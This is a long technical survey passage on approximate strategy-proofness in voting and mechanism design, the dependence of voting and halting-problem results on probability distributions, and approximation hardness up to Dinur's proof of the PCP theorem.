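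Limiting how much a voter can gain by lying is different from limiting how often he can gain. Suppose a rule draws the winner by lot with probability 0.999 and otherwise elects the alternative that voter 1 ranks last. Voter 1 can gain on every profile by reversing his ranking, but never more than 0.001. With plurality and 1,000 voters, a given voter can gain by lying on fewer than 1% of profiles under impartial culture, but his gain can be as large as 1.

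Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, argue that people often ignore small gains from lying, because lying is psychologically uncomfortable and finding a useful lie takes effort. But tolerating small gains does not widen the choice of deterministic rules. If a lie changes the winner from b to c, the liar may value c at 1 and b at 0, and so gain 1. For any ε below 1, a deterministic rule with at least three possible winners is therefore ε-strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

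### Voting by lottery

Using randomness helps little if voters must never be able to gain by lying. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of unilateral rules, which depend on only one voter's ballot, and duple rules, which have at most two possible winners. For example, random dictatorship draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. It treats all voters alike, and nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only when its owner is drawn, and it then decides the winner alone. But an alternative that only 1% of voters rank first still wins 1% of the time.

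In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) asked how well strategy-proof lotteries can approximate rules that elect the highest-scoring alternative. For rules that award points by position on each ballot, his lottery draws a voter at random and elects an alternative from that voter's ballot, with probability proportional to the points for its position. Each alternative then wins with probability proportional to its total score.

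For plurality, this lottery is random dictatorship. Suppose the leader has a share s of the votes and the other k − 1 alternatives split the rest evenly, which is the worst case. The winner's expected number of votes, as a fraction of the leader's, is

s + (1 − s)²/((k − 1)s).

This is smallest when s = 1/√k, where it equals 2/(√k + 1). The lottery therefore guarantees two thirds of the leader's votes with four alternatives, but only 18% with 100. Procaccia proved that no strategy-proof lottery can improve on this by more than a constant factor. His results for four rules are as follows:

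| Rule | Score of an alternative | Share of the best score that a strategy-proof lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | Of order 1/√k |
| Borda | k − 1 points for first place, down to 0 for last | Slightly over 1/2 |
| Copeland | Number of others it beats by majority | Slightly over 1/2 |
| Maximin | Support in its worst pairwise contest | No useful share |

Under Borda scoring, half the best score is a weak guarantee, because an alternative drawn at random, ignoring the ballots, averages half the highest possible score. As the number of alternatives grows, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee a share of the best score that stays above one half by a fixed amount.

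### Tolerating a small gain

Combining randomness with a small tolerance works much better. Birrell and Pass showed how to turn any ordinary voting rule into an ε-strategy-proof lottery that usually elects the same winner. For each alternative j, let dⱼ be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the original rule to elect j. The lottery elects j with probability proportional to 1 − dⱼ/D, or never if this is negative, where

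D = k(k + 1 + ε)/ε.

One voter can change each dⱼ by at most 1, which shifts the probabilities too little for him to gain more than ε.

With three alternatives and ε = 0.001, D is about 12,000, so in an election with 100 million voters the lottery never elects an alternative that would need more than about 12,000 changed ballots to win. Under plurality, changing one ballot can reduce the leader's margin by two votes, so a leader more than about 24,000 votes ahead is certain to win. If the leader is 12,000 votes ahead of the runner-up and the third alternative is far behind, the runner-up wins one time in three.

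The lottery must be allowed to pick someone other than the original rule's winner when an election is close. If it had to pick that winner with probability at least 90% on every profile, a lie that changed the original winner from b to c would raise c's chance of winning from at most 10% to at least 90%. The liar could then gain 0.8. Birrell and Pass prove that only dictatorships have ε-strategy-proof approximations of this kind.

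ε also cannot be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of voters. Suppose 40% of voters rank c first, 30% report a, b, c and 30% report b, a, c. Plurality elects c. The supporters of b then switch one by one to reporting a, b, c, until a has 60% of the vote and wins. Each switch can lower the chance of c by at most ε, because otherwise a supporter of b who liked a almost as much, and valued c at 0, could gain more than ε by switching. If a lottery elects the plurality winner both before and after the 0.3n switches, the chance of c falls from 1 to 0, so ε must be at least 10/(3n).

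Birrell and Pass's more sweeping claim, that only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are ε-strategy-proof when ε is below 1/(nk³), is too strong. A lottery that uses plurality with probability ε and random dictatorship otherwise is ε-strategy-proof however small ε is, but it is not such a mixture. It can't have duple components because it always elects a unanimous favourite, and it can't be a mixture of unilateral rules alone because a voter's effect on the probabilities depends on how others vote. Their proof shows that lying doesn't pay for voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires that lying never pays for any utilities. The counterexample doesn't help approximate plurality, however, because it almost always behaves like random dictatorship.

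### Strategy-proofness in the large

One can also assume that a participant in a market knows less about the others. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, study mechanisms, which are procedures that turn people's reports into outcomes such as purchases or school places. They assume that a participant does not know the others' actual reports but believes, possibly wrongly, that these are independent draws from one distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε > 0, no lie gains more than ε on average once there are enough participants.

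This condition is weaker than ε-strategy-proofness in large markets, which must hold for every possible list of reports. It is stronger than requiring truth-telling to be an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which honesty need only be nearly optimal against one distribution that everybody knows to be correct.

Government bond auctions show how the gain from lying can depend on what a bidder knows about the other bids. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the highest price at which demand is at least as large as supply. Suppose there are two bonds per bidder, and every bidder is willing to pay up to $100 each for two. If all bid truthfully, the price is $100. If one bidder asks for only one bond, demand is one bond short of supply and the price falls to zero. This works with any number of bidders, so the auction is not ε-strategy-proof for small ε. But the bidder needs almost perfect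 knowledge of the other bids. When bids vary at random over the whole range, the chance that one bidder can move the price approaches zero as the market grows, and a bidder who cannot move the price does best to report his true demand.

In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid, so somebody who values a bond at $100 and expects bids above $60 to win should bid just over $60, however many others take part. Azevedo and Budish therefore classify this auction as manipulable in the large. They classify the "Boston mechanism" for assigning school places the same way, because parents can gain by listing a less popular school first. These lies require only general information, such as likely prices or how popular each school is. The evidence Azevedo and Budish review fits this classification, with considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but hardly any in uniform-price auctions with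 as few as 13 bidders.

Azevedo and Budish also prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if it treats participants alike and nobody ever prefers another participant's outcome to their own. A participant who copies another's report can gain by receiving that person's outcome or by changing the overall distribution of reports. The first gain is impossible because nobody prefers another's outcome, and the second shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

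For elections, the theorem shows that strategy-proofness in the large can be a weak condition. All voters get the same winner, so nobody can envy anybody. Every voting rule that treats voters alike therefore meets the condition, even one that elects the alternative with the fewest first-place votes. Forbidding any gain from lying is far stricter, even when the requirement takes account of what voters believe. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) considers randomized voting rules for at least three candidates that treat voters alike, meet a weakened, belief-based form of strategy-proofness, and violate a mild unanimity condition by at most ε. Every such rule is within a constant times ε of random dictatorship.

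Azevedo and Budish claim that requiring a mechanism to be strategy-proof in the large barely worsens its outcomes compared with relying on equilibrium behaviour. Suppose a mechanism produces good outcomes in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium where participants strategically misreport their preferences. A new mechanism can ask for their true preferences, estimate the distribution of preferences from the answers, and play the equilibrium strategy for each participant. In a large market the estimate is accurate, so the outcomes are nearly the same and participants gain almost nothing by lying. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of preferences, which participants draw independently from a common distribution. It also assumes that outcomes vary continuously with participants' beliefs. When they do not, requiring strategy-proofness in the large can make outcomes much worse.

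### Differential privacy

Strategy-proofness in the large relies on participants not knowing each other's reports, whereas differential privacy limits the gain from lying even for a participant who knows all the others' reports. A randomised mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^ε. Computer scientists introduced the condition to protect personal data, since it means an outcome reveals little about any one person's report.

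McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that it also limits the incentive to lie. Let U be a participant's expected utility if he tells the truth and U′ his expected utility if he lies. Utilities are never negative, and no probability grows by more than a factor of e^ε, so U′ ≤ e^ε U. Since U is at most 1,

U′ − U ≤ (e^ε − 1)U ≤ e^ε − 1.

For ε = 0.1 the gain is at most 0.105. Applying the same condition to the shortfalls 1 − U and 1 − U′ gives a sharper bound of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.050.

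The bound also covers groups, but it weakens as they grow. If ten people coordinate their reports, probabilities can change by a factor of up to e¹⁰ᵋ. With ε = 0.1, even the sharper bound allows each of them to gain up to 0.46.

McSherry and Talwar's "exponential mechanism" achieves differential privacy while usually choosing a good outcome. It gives each outcome r a score q(r), such as the revenue from a price, and chooses r with probability proportional to exp(εq(r)/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one person's report can change any score. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, apply it to a seller of software who can make unlimited copies at no cost. Suppose 10,000 buyers each value a copy at up to $1, and the seller considers every price from 1 cent to $1. With ε = 0.1, there is a 95% chance that the chosen price earns within $152 of what the best price on the list would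 earn. For fixed ε, this kind of loss grows like log n, where n is the number of buyers, while the exactly truthful auction Pai and Roth use for comparison can lose on the order of √n.

### When honesty has no advantage either

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz object in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) that the bound applies to every change of report. With ε = 0.1, a participant who gains at most 0.05 by lying also loses at most 0.05 by reporting at random. Differential privacy therefore gives participants hardly any reason to tell the truth.

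Lying can even be the best strategy whatever others do. For example, suppose the software seller chooses between prices of $0.50 and $0.90 and lets anybody buy at the chosen price. A buyer who values a copy at $1 can report $0.50. This lowers the revenue the seller expects at $0.90 but not at $0.50, so the lower price becomes more likely. If all buyers do this, the seller will usually charge $0.50 although everybody would have paid $0.90.

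Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding, so that a buyer gets a copy exactly when his reported value is at least the price. A buyer who values a copy at $1 but reports $0.50 then misses a gain of $0.10 whenever the price is $0.90. This loss outweighs what he gains from his small influence on the price, unless a price of $0.90 was unlikely.

Nissim and colleagues generalise this idea by occasionally running a second mechanism only to penalise lying. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person attends whichever funded programme he prefers. Suppose one person's utilities for the three are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The government usually picks the pair with the exponential mechanism, using average utility as the score. But with probability q it picks a pair at random and sends each person to the programme in that pair that his report ranks higher.

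A false ranking reverses the order of at least one pair. The random draw selects that pair a third of the time, and the liar then loses at least 1/3 in utility, so his expected loss from lying is at least q/9. His gain under the exponential mechanism is below 2ε. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the expected loss is at least 0.011 and the gain is below 0.01, so the combined mechanism is exactly strategy-proof. With 100,000 people, the exponential mechanism comes within 0.016 of the best average utility 95% of the time. As the population n grows, q and ε can both shrink, and the total loss falls like √(ln n/n).

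The method requires people to react to the outcome in a way the mechanism can restrict, such as by choosing a programme. Voters in an ordinary election have no choice to make once somebody has won.

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, instead let a person's report strongly affect his own outcome but hardly anyone else's. For example, a navigation service might ask drivers for their destinations and suggest routes. A driver's own route must depend heavily on his report, so the service cannot satisfy ordinary differential privacy. Their condition, joint differential privacy, requires only that the routes suggested to all the other drivers, taken together, be ε-differentially private with respect to his report. A driver who reports a false destination then gets useless directions and hardly changes the traffic.

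Suppose the suggested routes are also an approximate equilibrium, so that a driver gains at most α by ignoring his route when the others follow theirs. Kearns and colleagues prove that using the service and following its advice is within ε + α of a driver's best strategy. They allow drivers to opt out but assume that those who take part report truthfully. Pai and Roth describe a version that covers false reports, with a limit of 2ε + α that can shrink like n^(−1/4).

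A person can gain by lying even when each person's actions have little effect on others. Suppose people choose between the beach and the mountains, and everybody likes company. If all go to the same place, nobody wants to leave alone, so both choices are equilibria. An adviser asks people which place they prefer and sends everybody to the one the smaller group prefers. When the groups are almost equal, a member of the larger group can redirect the whole crowd by pretending to belong to the smaller one. To prevent this, the adviser's choice of equilibrium must not depend much on any one person's report.

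### Ratios and extra votes

The gain from lying can also be measured by a rule's incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a voter's utility. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies this ratio for rules that divide a budget among projects. Each voter approves some projects, and his utility is the share of the budget that those projects receive. Brandl and others had already proved that no strategy-proof rule can both give every voter some utility and always be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

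The Nash product rule divides a budget to maximise the product of the voters' utilities. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a}, {b, c} and {c}. The rule gives half the budget to a and half to c, so every voter has utility 1/2. If the first voter claims to approve only b, the rule gives 1/4 to a and 3/8 each to b and c. His true utility rises to 5/8, 1.25 times what he gets by being honest.

Aziz and colleagues prove that no lie can more than double a voter's utility under this rule, however many voters and projects there are. The rule is efficient and gives every voter some utility, so tolerating a factor of two removes the impossibility. They also show that two is the lowest possible factor under several combinations of the rule's fairness and efficiency properties. For three other rules, the factor grows in proportion to the number of voters or projects. In their experiments, the Nash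 product rule was among the worst by number of manipulable profiles, since somebody could gain by lying on almost every profile, but the gain was never large.

The same relaxation helps much less when the outcome is a ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters want the group ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs of alternatives as possible. With five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, no strategy-proof rule both treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences between pairs. Part of the proof was done by computer, and a proof checker has confirmed it. Rules that award points by position have an unbounded incentive ratio, because a lie can raise a voter's utility from zero to a positive amount. For ten alternatives, the Kemeny rule, which minimises total disagreement with the voters, has a ratio between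 35 and 45. Ordering the alternatives by the worst position that any voter gives them brings the ratio down to 8.

Measuring the gain from a lie as a ratio or a difference requires numerical utilities, which ballots do not show. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* avoids utilities by comparing a lie with extra honest votes. Its measure, manipulation leverage, is the number of extra copies of his honest ballot a voter needs to always get an outcome at least as good as his best lie would get him.

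Suppose 101 voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the manipulator) | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | b, c, d, a |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 49 | d, c, b, a |

Under the Borda count, with three points for first place, d beats c by 225 to 224. The single transferable vote also elects d. The manipulator prefers c to d, and can make c win under either rule by ranking c first. Under Borda, two more copies of his honest ballot would also make c win, since each gives c one point and d none. Under the single transferable vote, he would need 100 copies, enough to form a majority, to guarantee a result at least as good however ties are broken.

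With k candidates and n voters, the leverage of the Borda count is k − 2, whatever the number of voters. It is about n/2 for plurality and n − 1 for the single transferable vote. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, a lie can be worth 2 honest votes under Borda, about 500 under plurality and 999 under the single transferable vote. Under impartial culture, the fraction of profiles that are manipulable is of order 1/√n for both plurality and Borda, so the two rules are much more alike by that measure.

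No rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win on some profile can guarantee a leverage below k − 2 for electorates of every size. Borda is therefore optimal by this measure, but it can fail to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. If a rule treats voters alike and elects the larger group's favourite whenever voters submit only two different rankings, its leverage is at least (n − 1)/2.

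## How the choice of probability distribution decides the answer

Incentive ratios and manipulation leverage describe the worst case, so they hold however people vote. Theorems about how often a rule produces a cycle, or how often somebody can manipulate it, usually assume impartial culture. Under a different distribution, the same rule may fail very often or never.

No such theorem can hold for every distribution, because a distribution can put all its probability on profiles where the rule behaves well, as Friedgut and colleagues note for manipulation. For example, suppose an odd number of voters each toss a coin to choose between the ranking a, b, c and its reverse. Majority rule always returns one of these two rankings, so it never produces a cycle. With many voters, it also disagrees with any given voter almost half the time, and a and c each come first half the time, so it is far from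 every degenerate rule. Mossel's theorem excludes this example by requiring every ranking to have positive probability.

The distance between two rules depends on the distribution too, so the quantitative version of Arrow's theorem can also be trivially true. If all voters always agree, majority rule never produces a cycle, but it always gives the same result as a dictatorship.

### Are uniform voters a fair test?

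List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, objects that real majority cycles are much less common than calculations under impartial culture suggest, and calls impartial culture an unstable limiting case. In an example like his, the ranking *abc* has a probability one percentage point above 1/6, *bca* has a probability one point below, and the other four rankings stay at 1/6. With a million voters, *a* has an expected lead of 20,000 votes over each rival, while random variation in the lead is typically about 1,000. So *a* almost certainly beats both rivals, which rules out a cycle. A small tilt can also make a cycle almost certain in a large electorate, if it makes *abc*, *bca* and *cab* each slightly more likely than their reverses.

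In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (2003), Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved that the 8.8% chance of a majority cycle under impartial culture is the highest possible for three alternatives in the limit of many independent voters, unless the population's own majority preferences are cyclic. They conjecture that impartial culture also maximizes the chance of a cycle for more alternatives. Since any other distribution without a built-in cycle makes cycles no more likely, they warn that a model with fewer cycles may give no insight into real politics.

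The result does not apply to electorates of a fixed size. Suppose the ranking a, b, c has probability just above 1/2, and the rankings c, a, b and b, c, a each have probability just below 1/4. About three quarters of voters prefer a to b, and about three quarters prefer b to c, but a and c are almost tied. A cycle then occurs whenever c beats a, which happens nearly half the time until the electorate is large enough for a's tiny advantage over c to matter.

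List's tilted electorate is consistent with the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, which *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* notes now cover independent voters who share any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. The tilt makes majority rule put *a* first almost every time, so majority rule is close to a rule on Mossel's list that always puts *a* first. This closeness is harmless because, under majority rule, *a* wins only as long as voters prefer it. The distance between rules depends mainly on the profiles that are likely to occur, so a rule that responds to voters can be close to one that ignores them.

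### Voters who influence one another

Real voters also talk to each other and follow the same news, so their rankings are not independent. Koehler and Mossel, in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, studied a model of this that the physicists Raffaelli and Marsili had introduced. Let d(i, j) be the number of pairs of alternatives that voters i and j put in opposite orders. With n voters, the probability of a profile is proportional to

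exp(−(β/n) × the sum of d(i, j) over all i and j).

Profiles with less disagreement are therefore more likely, and β sets the strength of the effect. Similar formulas in physics describe magnets, with β as the inverse of the temperature. The atoms point in random directions at high temperatures, where β is small, and line up at low temperatures. Setting β = 0 gives impartial culture. For any β, each voter taken alone is equally likely to have any ranking. One can generate such profiles by repeatedly picking a voter at random and redrawing that voter's ranking with a slight lean towards the electorate's current average.

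With three alternatives, the behaviour changes abruptly at β = 3/4. Below this value, every rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives either is close to a degenerate rule or produces cycles with at least some fixed probability, however many voters there are. Above it, the chance of a cycle under majority rule is exponentially small in the number of voters. For β below 3/4 and many voters, Koehler and Mossel give the exact chance of a majority cycle as

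1 − (3/2π) × arccos(−3/(9 − 4β)).

| β | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Above 0.75 | Tends to 0 |

The fraction inside the arccos is the correlation between two of the majority margins, such as a over b and b over c. It is −1/3 under impartial culture and falls to −1/2 as β approaches 3/4. If three margins have equal variance and pairwise correlations of −1/2, the variance of their sum is zero, so they must add up to zero. A cycle requires the margins to be all positive or all negative, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

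Koehler and Mossel cover all rules below the critical point by proving that an event's probability tends to zero in the correlated model if and only if it does so under impartial culture. A rule that almost never produces cycles among mildly correlated voters therefore almost never does so among independent ones. By Mossel's theorem, such a rule is close to a degenerate rule under impartial culture, and so it is also close to that rule in the correlated model.

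Above the critical point, voters lean toward a common view, which varies from one draw to the next. Just above it, they still disagree a great deal, so majority rule remains far from every dictatorship. By symmetry, each alternative comes first equally often. Majority rule thus avoids cycles without being close to a degenerate rule. With k alternatives, the impossibility holds when β is below 1/(k − 1). The model is past its critical point when β exceeds 3/(k + 1), and Koehler and Mossel conjecture that this value is the exact threshold.

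Correlation has this effect only if it extends across the electorate. In a second model, where voters come in pairs and influence only their partners, the quantitative version of Arrow's theorem holds for every β. As β increases, the chance of a majority cycle falls from 8.8% to about 7.1% at β ≈ 0.5, then rises back towards 8.8% because partners who always agree act like a single voter. Koehler and Mossel conclude that more coordination within close-knit groups can make cycles more common.

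### Machines that fall off the tape

"Almost all programs" depends on a distribution in the same way. The algorithm of Hamkins and Miasnikov decides halting for almost all programs on a one-ended tape, because the head usually soon falls off the end, but the share it decides approaches 100% slowly as the number of states, n, grows. A random walk stays on the tape for k steps with probability about 0.8/√k, and a machine moves like a random walk until it first repeats a state, typically after about √n steps. The share of undecided programs is therefore at most about 0.8/n^(1/4), or 8% for 10,000 states.

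On nearly all these machines, the head falls off the tape before the machine does anything interesting. If falling off counted as halting, the share of programs that halt would tend to 100% instead of 0%, and the algorithm would work just as well. For almost all programs, the algorithm also decides other undecidable questions, such as whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs.

When the tape is infinite in both directions, Hamkins and Miasnikov can guarantee much less. Each of a program's 2n instructions avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of programs that have no instruction to halt, and therefore never do, tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether an algorithm could always decide more than half of all programs, and admitted that the answer's dependence on the kind of tape was unsatisfactory. *Generic case completeness* (2016)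 still listed deciding almost all programs on a two-ended tape as an open problem.

Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, proved that if the set of programs is restricted slightly, to normalized machines, no algorithm decides halting for almost all of them on either kind of tape. In a normalized machine, the instructions at the beginning of the program may not refer to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has a normalized equivalent, so this restriction does not reduce what the machines can compute.

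Even for the original machines, Rybalov had shown in 2007 that the undecided share cannot shrink exponentially fast, because each program has many copies that behave the same way. For any proposed halting algorithm, one can build a program that runs the algorithm on whatever program it receives as input, then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The algorithm gives a wrong answer, or none, about whether this program or any of its copies halts on its own text. If the program has m states, adding n − m unreachable states with arbitrary instructions gives copies that make up 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵐ of all n-state programs. For fixed m, this share shrinks only polynomially as n grows.

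### Rare failures and trivial successes

Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that almost any result is possible if one can choose how to number the programs. For algorithms that may answer "I don't know" but are never wrong, the share of unanswered cases can tend to 0 under one numbering and must tend to 1 under another. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++; otherwise it halts at once. Any C++ program can be rewritten in this language, but with 256 possible characters, fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ texts of 100 characters does anything but halt at once. An algorithm that only checks for the spaces is therefore almost always right. Valmari calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result" and includes among them the machines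 that fall off the tape.

A practical check is to remove the trivial cases and see whether the limit returns. *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, 2005) does this for a real but very simple programming language with eight characters, in which the only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket. Even so, the share of texts of length n that are valid programs shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√n. If invalid texts count as never halting, the answer "never halts" is therefore almost always correct.

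When Köhler and colleagues counted only valid programs, the limit applied again. They took any program of m characters and put in front of it a loop that the machine always skips. Because the loop can contain any valid code, the resulting copies make up at least 1/8ᵐ⁺² of the valid programs of every sufficient length. They proved that in languages where copies are this common, every algorithm errs on at least some fixed positive share of program–input pairs at infinitely many sizes. At infinitely many other sizes, however, a suitable algorithm can make its error rate as small as one likes. Lynch had found a limit that holds at all large sizes, for numberings that encode every program almost as briefly as possible. Under such a numbering, each algorithm that is never wrong leaves at least some fixed share of programs unanswered.

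The result for correlated voters passes the same check. Just above β = 3/4, almost every profile of a large electorate contains substantial disagreement, so removing the unanimous profiles hardly changes the chance of a cycle. Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem for the one-ended tape fails the check, because removing the machines that fall off leaves a vanishing share of programs, and the theorem gives no information about those. Hamkins and Miasnikov describe their measure as the most natural one, so using a natural measure does not rule out a trivial success.

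Copies can also make the halting problem easy to approximate. If a language ignores everything after the end of a program, most long texts consist of a short program followed by ignored characters. For programs that run without input, Valmari shows that a finite table of answers for the short programs brings the failure rate below any chosen positive level at every length. But if each program receives its own full text as input, every algorithm fails on at least a fixed share of programs for infinitely many lengths. The exact theorem applies equally to both versions of the halting problem.

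Changing the notation can even reverse whether a typical program is sure to finish. David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, compared the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, two notations for computation that can be translated into each other. In the lambda calculus, almost every large random expression is sure to finish computing, whatever the order of the steps. In combinatory logic almost none is, because a large random expression almost always contains any given smaller one, including some that can run forever.

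The proved limits may still be far too small to matter in practice. In Köhler and colleagues' language, if the program that defeats a halting algorithm has 1,000 characters, the proof guarantees only that its copies make up at least about one in 10⁹⁰⁵ valid programs. For C++, Valmari could not establish whether copies are common enough for this argument to work. He obtained a positive limit by excluding comments, which nearly all long C++ programs contain, and by counting pairs of a program and an input. That limit also shrinks exponentially with the length of the program that defeats the algorithm, so it does not rule out an algorithm that is right about nearly every program people write.

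## Optimisation problems where even approximate answers are hard

The halting theorems measure how often an algorithm must fail. For optimisation problems, the usual relaxation still requires an answer to every input but allows that answer to be somewhat worse than the best one. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Computer scientists call such a group a clique, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300.

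Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists, but a fairly large clique might be good enough. An algorithm for a maximisation problem has approximation ratio α if the value of its answer is always at least α times the maximum. For a minimisation problem, the value must always be at most α times the minimum. A ratio of 1 means an exact solution. The ratios that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve vary enormously from one NP-hard problem to another.

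### Knapsack, Max-3SAT and clique

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-hard because it includes subset sum as the special case where each item's value equals its weight. One exact method goes through the items one by one and keeps a table of the lightest way to reach each possible total value. If the values have 50 digits, the table is too large to store.

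Rounding the values keeps the table manageable. Suppose there are 100 items that each fit on their own, and the most valuable is worth V. Rounding every value down to a multiple of V/10,000 loses at most V/10,000 per item, or V/100 in total. The best selection is worth at least V, so solving the rounded problem exactly gives an answer within 1% of the best. In units of V/10,000, the rounded values are whole numbers up to 10,000, so totals cannot exceed a million, and 100 items require at most 100 million updates to the table. With n items and a tolerance of ε, the work grows like n³/ε. Any accuracy short of an exact answer is therefore feasible, and ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the work.

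The Max-3SAT problem is to set variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. Each clause involves three different variables and rules out one of the eight ways to set them. For example, "x or y or not z" fails only if x and y are false and z is true. If coin tosses set the variables, each clause holds with probability 7/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses hold. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee at least this fraction by setting one variable at a time, always choosing a value that maximises the average number of clauses that would hold if coin tosses set the remaining variables. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, for every ε > 0, guaranteeing a fraction 7/8 + ε of the maximum is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all hold at once.

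Almost no approximation is possible for clique. A single user counts as a clique, so a ratio of 1/n is trivial in a network of n users. Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that doing much better is NP-hard. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a clique of size n^(1−ε) from those with none larger than n^ε. With a billion users and ε = 0.1, these sizes would be about 126 million and 8, although the theorem only describes what happens as n grows.

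### The PCP theorem

NP-hardness of the exact problem does not rule out good approximations. It shows that one cannot efficiently distinguish constraint systems that can hold in full from systems where at least one constraint must fail, and one failure in a million hardly affects the ratio. To rule out approximation, one needs a gap between the two cases. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, provides it. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", and the theorem has two equivalent forms:

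- Proof checking: for every question in NP, there is a format for written proofs of a "yes" that a verifier can check by tossing coins and reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. If the answer is yes, some proof always passes. If the answer is no, every supposed proof fails with probability at least 1/2.
- Gap: there is a constant β < 1 such that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3SAT formulas whose clauses can all hold from formulas in which at most a fraction β of the clauses can hold.

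A small constraint system shows why these are equivalent. Five people sit in a ring, and each must join one of two teams so that neighbours are always on different teams. This is impossible because the teams would have to alternate around the ring and five is odd, but four of the five constraints can hold. Suppose somebody writes down a supposedly valid assignment as five bits, and a verifier picks one of the five constraints at random and reads the two bits it involves. The verifier finds a violation with probability at least 1/5, whatever the bits are. The highest probability with which any supposed proof can pass is therefore the largest share of constraints that can hold together, which here is 4/5.

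The same translation works in general. Given the gap form, the proof lists the variables' values, and the verifier picks a random clause and reads the three bits it involves. If at most a fraction β of the clauses can hold at once, t independent checks all pass with probability at most βᵗ, which is below 1/2 for some constant t.

In the other direction, each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses gives a constraint on the bits he reads, which holds when he accepts their values. He tosses few enough coins that there are only polynomially many outcomes. If the answer to the original question is no, at most half of these constraints can hold at once. One can rewrite each constraint as a fixed number K of three-variable clauses, at least one of which fails whenever the constraint does. At most a fraction 1 − 1/(2K) of the clauses can then hold at once, which gives the gap.

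In a ring of 1,001 people, there may be only one violation, and the verifier needs about 700 random checks to have an even chance of finding it. Ordinary proofs have the same weakness, because an attempted proof of a false statement may contain only one false step. The PCP theorem gives an efficient way to rewrite any proof in a form where every attempt to prove a false statement contains errors throughout.

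### Dinur's gap amplification

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem. He calls Irit Dinur's later proof the most famous example of a better version. Dinur starts with an NP-hard system of m constraints on pairs of variables, such as colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. If the constraints cannot all hold, at least a fraction 1/m must fail. Her construction repeatedly doubles this fraction until it reaches a fixed constant. Each round has three steps:

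1. Preparation. Replace each variable that appears in many constraints with several copies, and add constraints that force the copies to agree. Then add some constraints that always hold, so that the network of constraints becomes an expander, meaning that short random walks quickly spread out over all of it.
2. Powering. Replace the constraints with new ones that correspond to walks of t steps through the network. The new value of each variable lists proposed values for all the variables near it. The new constraint for a walk checks that the lists at its two ends agree with each other and satisfy the old constraints along the way. In the ring of 1,001, a walk of 100 steps crosses a given violation with probability about 1/10 instead of 1/1,001. In an expander, the violations can't be concentrated on a few walks, so the fraction of violated constraints grows by at least a constant times √t.
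3. Alphabet reduction. Each variable's value is now a long list. Encode the lists in a way that a verifier can check by reading a few bits, for which linearity testing is the usual tool. This returns the system to short values and divides the gap by a constant that does not depend on t.

If t is large enough, the gain from powering outweighs the losses in the other two steps, and the gap at least doubles. For a system that starts with a million constraints, 20 doublings are enough. Each round also multiplies the size of the system by some constant C, so after log₂ m rounds the size has grown by a factor of m^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in m.

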